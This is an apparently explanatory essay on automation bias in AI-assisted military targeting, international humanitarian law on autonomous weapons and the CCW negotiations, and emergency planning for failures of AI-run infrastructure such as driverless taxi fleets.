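In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an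 AI made almost no difference.

This is encouraging for armies because it suggests that future officers can use automated advice without simply obeying it, though it is less clear that their training is the reason. The cadets named the right side in 77 per cent of the practice rounds and the public in 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but it may not capture how confident each person felt. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

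The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure may overstate their distrust, because it seems to count cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with correct advice, and the comparison includes nearly all of them (516).

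A more important limitation is that the experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system does not flag it. If officials have described Minab correctly, the error there was of this kind, because staff were waiting for a warning that Maven was not designed to give. The cadets also had only ten aircraft to identify, so they were under far less pressure than staff approving 1,000 targets in a few days.

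More accurate software may not fix automation bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate. Even so, the software and its users together may make a smaller share of wrong decisions. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, and its users become so trusting that they catch only 10 per cent of its errors instead of 50. The share of wrong decisions still falls from 5 to 0.9 per cent. But if the military then uses the program for 1,000 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrong decisions rises from 5 to 9.

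People can also do harm by ignoring correct information from a computer. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. More trust in the computer might have saved the passengers. The crew of the Patriot battery that destroyed a British Tornado jet in 2003 made the opposite mistake of trusting their system too much.

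### Can AI reduce the harm?

There is a reasonable case that AI can reduce civilian harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how civilians were harmed, so that engineers could design AI for those specific problems. One problem was that nobody had noticed civilians in the area of fire. Software could, for instance, watch the surrounding streets while the operator concentrates on the target, and warn the operator when someone walks into range.

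The report also describes how forces in Afghanistan found less dangerous ways to carry out their missions after commanders told them to spare civilians. This supports the view that civilian harm can fall without weakening the military, but the report attributes the change to the commanders' orders, not to AI. The software proposals are plausible but still need evidence from actual operations.

Precise weapons reduce the number of bombs that miss and hit nearby houses, but this helps only if the target is the right one. The missiles at Minab, for example, seem to have gone where the planners sent them.

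Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company makes drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets the drones face, because the targets are camouflaged. His company and the other Ukrainian drone companies interviewed leave the final decision to strike with an operator, partly to protect civilians. He thinks automation works better in large offensives against targets in the open, and he wants drones to need less human control over time.

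Albergotti compares military AI with driverless cars, which can cause a shocking accident and still be safer than human drivers overall. The comparison is fair for individual decisions, but faster targeting is meant to allow more strikes, while a safer taxi doesn't usually lead people to make many times as many journeys. Before 2026, a team of 20 using Maven reportedly matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If strikes increase as much as they did in Somalia, the average harm per strike must fall by 58 per cent to keep total harm the same.

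Using AI targeting to carry out more strikes at the start of a war may end it sooner, saving lives that would not show up in a count of deaths per strike. Whether it does depends on how the enemy responds, which is much harder to predict than whether a missile will hit a building.

Researchers could test the narrower claim about safer strikes if they knew which strikes used AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses even that, whereas robotaxi companies must report their crashes. In one exception, Airwars reports, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the more than 85 targets that American forces attacked in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. If the military recorded AI use for every strike and shared the records with independent investigators, the investigators could compare strikes with and without AI in the same war and under the same rules.

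## Can an attacker lawfully use a weapon whose effects it cannot predict?

An artillery strike can be lawful even though the commander who orders it can't know exactly where each shell will land, because international humanitarian law doesn't require certainty. It requires the people who plan an attack to judge beforehand what they will hit and what harm civilians will suffer, and to call the attack off if the facts turn out differently. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has been joined by more than 170 states. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not joined, but customary law, which binds states without a treaty, imposes much the same core duties on them.

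Judges assess commanders on the information they had at the time. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An honest mistake can therefore be lawful, but an attacker who could have checked and didn't has a weak defence, which is why the school's website matters in the Minab case.

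### What a commander has to know

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A commander must therefore know what the object is when the weapon hits it, which may be some time after launch.

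An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a radar. Matching a tank's profile is nearly enough to establish that the target is lawful, because a tank is military by nature. A bus is harder to judge by its profile, because its legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a target while it carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. People can change status even faster. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, points out that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires (Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). The law protects that soldier from then on, whether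 or not the sensor can detect the change.

The protocol also bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not aim it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. In May 1995 forces under Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, fired unguided rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb from near the limit of their range, killing seven people. The tribunal found that the rockets could not hit specific targets at that distance. Artillery officers could have estimated in advance how widely the rockets would scatter. The attack was unlawful because homes filled the area where they might land.

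The same rockets might be lawful against tanks in an empty desert, so whether this ban applies usually depends on where the weapon is used. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that some autonomous weapons could be indiscriminate anywhere. Its main example is a system that keeps learning after activation, so that the user can no longer understand or predict what it will do.

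Under the proportionality rule, an attack is unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a strike has a 90 per cent chance of harming nobody and a 10 per cent chance of killing 30 people in a shelter. The most likely toll is zero, but the average is 0.1 × 30 = 3 deaths. The treaty doesn't specify how to combine such possibilities, and military lawyers generally treat the decision as a matter of judgement rather than calculation. But a commander who considered only the most likely result would ignore the possible deaths in the shelter. If nobody has a sound basis for the 10 per cent figure, perhaps because the weapon has never operated near shelters, the commander has no sound estimate of civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage.

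The military advantage can be just as uncertain. A weapon sent to destroy "a radar" may hit the one that guides an enemy's air defences, which might justify some risk to people nearby, or an old set that soldiers use for training, which might justify very little.

Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. If a weapon has no radio link after launch, its crew may be unable to stop it even if they see a school bus drive up to the target.

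Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. This is difficult if the operator does not know the target, time or place of the strike, a possibility noted in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A warning to a whole district to stay away from military radars for the rest of the day might help people who know where the radars are, but it is useless to a family that doesn't know one has just parked behind the house. The warning may also prompt radar crews to switch their radars off.

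Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to review whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers rely on test results to know how the weapon behaves in its expected use, so they also miss whatever the tests missed. Retraining can make a review out of date, just as it can earlier tests. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva, would have states review any change that significantly affects how a weapon chooses targets. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict they are.

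### Ten minutes or six hours

Suppose a commander wants to release a loitering weapon over a 25-square-kilometre district on the edge of a town. The weapon will dive on the source of any signal that matches an enemy air-defence radar. At 9 a.m. a surveillance drone shows two such radars, both in open fields and 600 metres from the nearest house. The commander expects no civilian deaths if the weapon hits either one.

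If the weapon switches itself off after ten minutes, that assessment will probably hold, because there is little time for a radar crew to pack up and drive into the town or for a crowd to gather in the field. The commander can consider the two likely strikes separately and satisfy each duty, much as with an ordinary missile.

If the weapon stays up for six hours, the 9 a.m. picture becomes less and less useful. A radar may move to a hospital car park, displaced families may camp beside it, or soldiers may put a new one on the roof of a telephone exchange. Gisel gives a similar warning about radars on infrastructure that civilians also use. For illustration, suppose that a change serious enough to make a strike unlawful happens somewhere in the district once every ten hours on average, at random. The chance of at least one such change within *t* hours is:

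P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

If the commander confines the weapon to a quarter of the district, and such changes are spread evenly across the district, one occurs in that area only once every 40 hours.

| Time in the air | Whole district | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 1 hour | 9.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 6 hours | 45 per cent | 14 per cent |

These probabilities show how likely the commander's original assessment is to go out of date while the weapon is still operating. They are not the chances of an unlawful strike, because the weapon may find nothing or may hit a radar that is still in its field. A narrower target profile would also help. If the weapon attacked only large radars that take a day to dismantle, few of the changes would matter.

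The commander might also keep the weapon up for six hours but require staff to renew its permission every ten minutes. The district would change just as often, but staff with good surveillance would have 36 chances to notice a change. Renewal depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, so the weapon would need to deactivate itself if the permission did not arrive.

The treaty rules don't set a maximum number of hours that a weapon can operate. Ten minutes over a busy market could be far too long, even though six hours over empty sea might raise no problem. The ICRC notes that armies already work within such limits, mostly using today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, where there are no civilians and a person can usually intervene.

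The ICRC says commanders must ensure that any and all possible strikes would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole period. Hardly any weapon could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because even an ordinary shell can fall short and hit a house. But the ICRC also says commanders must account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes, which is closer to the test in the Galić case. On that reading, the six-hour flight is hard to justify in a town, because the commander can easily foresee that something will change, though not what.

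### When the power goes off

An attack can also harm civilians later, through what lawyers call its reverberating effects. A substation that powers an army headquarters can be a military objective even if it also supplies a town. When it is destroyed, the town's water pumps stop, sewage treatment fails and hospitals switch to generators. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition bombing destroyed most of Iraq's electricity supply, and waterborne disease spread as pumping and treatment broke down. Researchers have attributed tens of thousands of deaths to the aftermath, though sanctions and uprisings in the same period make it hard to tell how many resulted from the bombing.

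The proportionality rule requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" but doesn't apply those words to the civilian harm. The ICRC and many lawyers conclude that indirect harm counts if the attacker can reasonably foresee it. The Pentagon's law of war manual, by contrast, generally leaves out remote harms, partly because they are difficult to predict and partly because the side that controls the population has the main responsibility for protecting it. But if an attacker expects that striking a power plant will cut electricity to a connected hospital and cause deaths very soon afterward, the manual does count those deaths.

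An invented example shows how much depends on the period considered:

| Period | What might happen | Chance × deaths | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Two workers are inside the substation | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| First day | The hospital's generator fails | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 3 |
| First month | The water stays off and disease spreads | 0.25 × 120 = 30 | 33 |

A planner who looks ahead a month rather than a day weighs 33 expected deaths against the military advantage, rather than three. The month's figure is by far the least certain, because engineers might restore the water in two days, aid agencies might bring in tankers, or the enemy might divert its fuel to the army. If the chance of a long water failure were anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, that row would contribute 6 to 60 expected deaths.

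This supports the manual's point that remote harm is hard to predict, but it doesn't support leaving that harm out. Omitting the row has the same effect as entering zero, which is outside the range of plausible figures. Attackers also know more than they did in 1991. Iraq showed that a city loses its running water when the power fails, so no air force can now claim to be surprised by this, and a water engineer could probably estimate how long the tanks will last.

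More than 80 states, including the United States, endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas in Dublin in 2022. They promised to take account of indirect effects that they can reasonably foresee. The declaration, which is not legally binding, sets no time limit, so the dispute over how far ahead to look is now about what states can "reasonably" foresee.

Automation makes this harder in one respect, because later effects depend on combinations of strikes. Suppose a water supply can run on either of two substations, so it stops only if both are destroyed. A planner who assesses each strike separately will correctly conclude that neither would stop the water, and approve both. The same could happen if two autonomous weapons each chose a substation without communicating. Someone has to assess the strikes together, and the number of combinations grows with the number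 of targets an army attacks in a day. With 1,000 targets, there are 499,500 possible pairs.

### The proposed ban and the replies

The ICRC wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable. It defines the unpredictable ones as systems "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets, duration, area and scale. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and under effective supervision.

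The definition has changed slightly. The 2021 version, quoted in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, covered weapons designed or used so that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", but didn't mention functioning. The omission matters for a weapon such as a ship's gun that fires only at missiles over open sea, because its crew can predict the effects well even if an opaque neural network runs it. A treaty would also have to settle whether a weapon must fail on all three counts to be illegal, or only one. Both versions use the word "sufficiently" without specifying how much understanding is enough.

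Blanchard and colleagues object that a ban of this kind needs a cutoff, but predictability is a matter of degree. No weapon in real use is completely predictable or completely unpredictable. They also argue that an unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do only negligible harm.

Blanchard and colleagues propose grading the risk instead. Their example matrix has five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, and each cell gives a rating from negligible to extreme. They then adjust for the strength of the evidence. Suppose testers estimate the chance that a weapon attacks the wrong target at under 20 per cent, but have little data. That risk could be treated like one of 20 to 40 per cent that rests on strong evidence, which raises the rating from low to high for harm of "major" severity. This is a sensible way to handle unpredictability because it prevents an army from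 using a lack of data as evidence of safety.

But some of the illustrative ratings are alarming. The matrix classes "serious" harm with a likelihood of up to 20 per cent as negligible. That risk is not negligible to a civilian, and an army that carried out ten attacks, each with a 20 per cent risk, would have an 89 per cent chance of causing serious harm at least once. Blanchard and colleagues call the matrix a starting point and acknowledge that such tools have many critics, but anyone who adopted it would need much finer bands for low likelihoods.

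To decide how much risk to tolerate, they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × V₁) ÷ (C × V₂)

I measures how severely the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C measures how important the military interest is in that case. V₁ and V₂ are the general values the international community assigns to the principle and to the interest. A higher W means a stronger case for protecting the principle. For example, if V₁ and V₂ are equal, I is 4 and C is 2, then W is 2. Blanchard and colleagues don't assign real numbers because any choice would look arbitrary without agreement among states.

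This kind of balancing suits proportionality, which already requires commanders to weigh harm against advantage. It fits distinction badly because the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians however great the military benefit, so a high value of C can't make an indiscriminate weapon lawful. The method could help reviewers compare weapons that already meet the requirement of distinction.

Other critics think no new ban is needed, because a weapon is already illegal if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. In September 2026 Russia told a preparatory meeting in Geneva that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). It added that such weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The ICRC agrees that current law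 prohibits some of these weapons, but wants precise rules that designers and soldiers can follow. At the Geneva meeting, Austria warned against leaving every country to interpret the law for itself.

Limits on time, area and target type can let an attacker foresee a weapon's effects again, as the ten-minute flight shows. The ICRC accepts this argument too, since it would permit many autonomous weapons under such limits. The two sides disagree mainly about who should set the limits. A commander under pressure has a reason to extend the time limit from ten minutes to an hour, and a treaty would make that harder.

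### The American directive

The United States sets its own limits through Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and it doesn't ban any category of weapon for being unpredictable.

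It does deal with unpredictability in other ways. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming fire.

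In the loitering case, the directive would require the weapon to respect a six-hour limit if the commander had set one, but whether six hours over a town is too long would remain a question for the law of war. A directive is also easier to change than a treaty, because a defense secretary can rewrite it, although Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes. The directive lets the department waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. The Pentagon's drive to remove internal approval barriers may also put pressure on the senior review.

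Maven, the software that recommended the school in Minab as a target, is a decision-support system, so neither the directive's rules for autonomous weapons nor the ICRC's proposed ban would have covered it. The ICRC leaves such tools out of its paper, but the officers who use them still have all the ordinary duties to verify targets and weigh the harm.

### What states have agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. From 2024 to 2026 the group of experts worked on "elements" for a possible instrument.

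The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Under the draft, states should also restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, and ensure that it can't significantly change its own mission by learning in the field. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft kept the prohibition and included requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. But it dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would have ruled out the bus as a target.

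The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Some form of the rule on unforeseeable effects seems to have survived, because a few hours before the adoption Türkiye still listed the paragraph containing it among those that sounded binding (United Nations). The chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told delegates that the measures to reduce risk depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

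Even in the earlier drafts, the rule was weaker than the ICRC's proposed ban. It forbids using a weapon if nobody can anticipate its effects *as the law already requires*, so a state that thinks its present practice is lawful can agree to it without changing anything. Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations and that "must" in the text reflects each state's existing duties, which for Türkiye don't include those under Additional Protocol I.

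In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained (The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*). Such resolutions don't bind states, and the few opponents include several of the countries most likely to build these weapons.

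The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. The ICRC and campaigners such as Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted a treaty within one year, and about 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on two years.

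The experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

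If the talks stall again, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. It would not bind states that stayed out, though it might make the banned weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use. A ban can also weaken when its members feel threatened. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, have recently left the landmine treaty.

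## How can public services and civilians prepare for failures nobody can specify?

Emergency planners mostly deal with unknown causes by planning for consequences. They work out what a town would do without electricity, running water, clear roads or working phones, whether the cause is a storm, a saboteur or a faulty program. The consequences are few enough to prepare for, even though the possible causes are endless and AI adds more.

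### All-hazards planning

Planners call this approach all-hazards planning. The standard American manual, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), published by the federal disaster agency FEMA, gives floods, wildfires and chemical leaks as examples. They start at different speeds and cover different areas, but any of them may force a city to evacuate people and open shelters. The city can so write one evacuation plan and add short supplements for what is specific to each hazard. FEMA warns planners not to treat a plan as a script, and suggests testing it on scenarios of different kinds and sizes.

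FEMA's *Comprehensive Planning Guide 101 (CPG 101)* divides the work into six steps. A city with driverless taxis might follow them like this:

1. Form a team that includes outsiders, such as the hospitals, the electricity company and the taxi operators.
2. Identify the hazards and assess the risks.
3. Set priorities and goals, for example that an ambulance can reach every district with all the traffic signals dark.
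4. Develop and compare courses of action, and list the resources and information each one needs.
5. Write the plan, review it, get it approved and send it to everyone who has a part in it.
6. Practise the plan, then revise it.

The first step would probably have helped San Francisco most if taken before its 2025 blackout, because Waymo knew how its cars responded to traffic lights that had lost power, and the dispatchers knew which roads mattered.

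Britain also prepares for consequences that many risks share, "regardless of their cause", according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The register covers 87 risks, including a new one, "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. The government has also raised its rating for a loss of drinking water to catastrophic. It treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, which builds up over years and can make other emergencies worse.

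A plan can unintentionally depend on an emergency having one particular cause. British pandemic plans before 2020 were based on influenza, and the official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The cause of a failure also matters once repairs begin. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, compares a power cut caused by AI with one caused by a thunderstorm. Both leave people without electricity, but instead of clearing fallen trees, engineers dealing with the AI failure may have to find the program disrupting the grid, shut it down and remove false data from the power company's systems. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can keep running for that long even if nobody knows the cause, but after that it depends on somebody having found it.

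### When events leave the plan behind

An all-hazards plan still assumes that someone has listed the right consequence. Resilience engineering, which Erik Hollnagel, David Woods, Nancy Leveson and others established as a field in the 2000s, studies how organisations adapt to consequences that nobody listed. Hollnagel names four abilities they need: to respond to events, to monitor what might soon become a problem, to learn from experience and to anticipate changes further off.

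His method for assessing them also has four steps. Assessors describe the organisation and its limits, write questions about each ability, ask staff to rate the answers, and combine the ratings into a profile to compare with a later one. At a water company, they might ask whether the night shift could open the main valves by hand, who would notice a sensor that had shown the same reading for six hours, what changed after the last near miss, and what would happen if the software supplier went bankrupt.

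Woods adds that an organisation close to its limit often looks healthy, so managers should monitor its spare capacity. In the illustrative queue of robotaxi requests, waits were still short at 130 requests a minute, although on average only five of the 70 remote assistants were free.

Most of the evidence for resilience engineering comes from case studies, and staff may rate their own organisation too highly. The self-assessment questions still take little effort to ask.

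### Choosing a plan without odds

Either exercise will probably leave a city with more ideas than money. The usual way to choose is to forecast the future and buy the best protection against it, which fails if nobody can agree on the forecast. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe an alternative from RAND called robust decision making. It begins with a plan and looks for the futures in which that plan fails:

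1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the plan's successes from its failures.
4. The decision-makers weigh the cost of fixing those weaknesses, then choose a plan or revise one and start again.

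In 2007 RAND worked with a water agency in Southern California to test its long-range plan, which had ignored climate change, against 200 modelled futures. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. Costs rose that far only when rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent while noticeably less rain soaked into the ground and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. If the agency took the same first steps but reviewed its position every five years and corrected course, the number of expensive futures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version of this approach with extra recycling and storage, which cut the number to 25.

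These are counts of modelled futures, so 25 out of 200 doesn't mean a 12.5 per cent chance of failure. The model also can't include a problem its authors didn't think of.

A much smaller example needs no computer. Suppose a city wants ambulances to get through when traffic breaks down, and can afford one of three plans. It could install a data link that lets dispatchers order robotaxis off a street. It could fit batteries to the traffic signals on routes to its hospitals. Or it could train crews to direct traffic by hand and give them tow trucks. For each plan, planners estimate how many of 100 urgent ambulance journeys would arrive more than ten minutes late (the figures are invented):

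| Plan | Power cut | Robotaxi fleet stops | Signal software fails | Power cut, no mobile network | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to operators | 18 | 8 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| Signal batteries | 6 | 30 | 28 | 22 | 30 |
| Crews and tow trucks | 15 | 14 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

The city picks the crews because their worst result is the least bad, and it can do this without estimating how likely a robotaxi fleet is to stop. The crews are the best option in only one of the four emergencies, but they never do very badly, because they use none of the software that might fail.

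This caution has a drawback in a plain power cut, when the batteries would save nine more journeys from delay than the crews. In either of the software failures, the crews would save 16 more than the batteries. If those were the only three emergencies, the batteries would be better on average if more than 64 per cent of emergencies were plain power cuts (16 ÷ 25), which is surely the case in many cities. A council could defend choosing batteries, provided that it accepted 30 late journeys on the day the taxis stopped.

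The answer also depends on which failures are on the list. Suppose a critic adds a power cut during a snowstorm, when half the crews can't get to work, and the estimates are 40 late journeys with the link, 15 with batteries and 38 with crews. The worst result for crews is now 38, so batteries become the best choice because their worst result is 30. In robust decision making, this is a reason to return to the first step. The city might buy fewer tow trucks and put batteries at the junctions that crews would struggle to reach in snow.

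### Fallbacks and what they cost

The best evidence for keeping manual controls comes from the recovery after a cyberattack in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. The outage would have lasted much longer if the companies had replaced those breakers with ones that only a computer could operate. Manual control could not have stopped Spain's grid from collapsing in its final half minute, but crews still need it to restart a grid after a collapse.

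Jackson recommends that infrastructure companies keep a way to run without AI, and accepts that it may be less efficient and will cost money to maintain. Part of that cost is keeping staff in practice. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off the automation. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out which instrument had failed. Utility staff who practice only manual tasks, such as turning valves, might similarly lose the ability to work out which valve to turn.

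A backup should not be vulnerable to the same failure as the system it replaces. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. A spare computer running the same security software was likely to crash too, but staff could still use a paper list of patients. Dispatchers face the same problem if their backup radio system depends on the network that has failed. Jackson advises emergency services to find out in advance where their communications rely on AI.

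Releasing an update in stages limits how many copies of a system fail together. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes. If it had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since adopted staged releases. Staging delays updates, which matters when an update closes a security hole that criminals are already using. It also misses faults that appear only at scale. Waymo's check for dark traffic signals had worked without trouble in smaller outages, and the problem appeared only in a larger one.

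Jackson also proposes rate limits, which cap how many actions a program can take in a given time. A controller that is allowed to close only two valves an hour can't cut off a whole town before the morning shift arrives. It also can't close 20 valves quickly when a main bursts, so someone must be able to lift the limit.

Spare staff are expensive because keeping one desk occupied day and night takes about five employees. Fifty extra desks for remote assistants would need 250 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Companies can get some of the benefit by training office workers to help in a surge, though those workers would have to reach a computer during a power cut.

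Drills are cheaper, and nearly everyone recommends them, but the evidence that they work is weaker than their popularity suggests. A 2017 review of health-emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found gains in participants' knowledge and confidence, but few studies could show that a real response had gone better. Drills do reliably expose gaps. A control room that switches off its dispatch software for an hour on a quiet night will learn whether staff can still find the paper maps, though any missing maps must then be paid for.

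Aviation offers the strongest case for reporting incidents and investigating them independently. American pilots and controllers have sent confidential reports of mistakes to NASA since 1976, and the agency that investigates crashes does not regulate airlines. A joint safety group of airlines, manufacturers and regulators, which draws on incident data, credits its work with helping reduce the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the reduction came from the reports. For AI, secrecy is the obvious obstacle because the company that runs a system usually holds the only full record of what it did.

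Households can prepare without any of this information. The British government advises storing at least 2.5 to 3 litres of drinking water per person per day, or 30 to 36 litres for a family of four over three days. A torch, a battery radio and some cash are useful in a power cut, whatever its cause. Jackson also suggests a second bank account that no AI agent can access. These preparations are harder for people who live in one room or have no money to spare, and they are not enough for someone whose breathing machine runs on mains electricity. FEMA therefore tells planners to learn who lives in an area before deciding what its residents can do for themselves.

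### What the rules require

California has made several of these measures compulsory for driverless fleets. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, companies must respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds over a two-way link and give them access to a manual override, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can electronically order an area closed to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. Companies must also report every time a car becomes immobilised, which could supply some of the data San Francisco lacked.

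California's rules require driverless car companies to include instructions in their plans for how emergency crews can remove a car from the road, and to support the crews' training (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Police can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

A 30-second limit for answering calls is a great improvement on a 53-minute call. But answering quickly doesn't by itself get a car moving, and a car can't follow an order to leave while it is boxed in by traffic or waiting for its own remote assistant. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, more than 30 Waymo cars were stuck at the San Francisco fireworks.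 The orders also create a new risk, because a hacker who could forge one might empty a district of taxis or send them all down the same street.

The rules also require staged testing. A company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to run a commercial service with ordinary cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure is still consistent with a failure every 17,000 miles or so, and testing a few cars doesn't show how a fleet of 800 will behave. The department's authority to restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it drives in is more useful for managing the risks of a large fleet. Regulators can act quickly when they have such authority, as the department did when it banned Waymo from freeways.

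The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that detects dangerous water pressure would count, but one that forecasts demand might not. Makers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, and design a robust system that people can oversee and stop. Organisations that use the system must assign trained people to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027.

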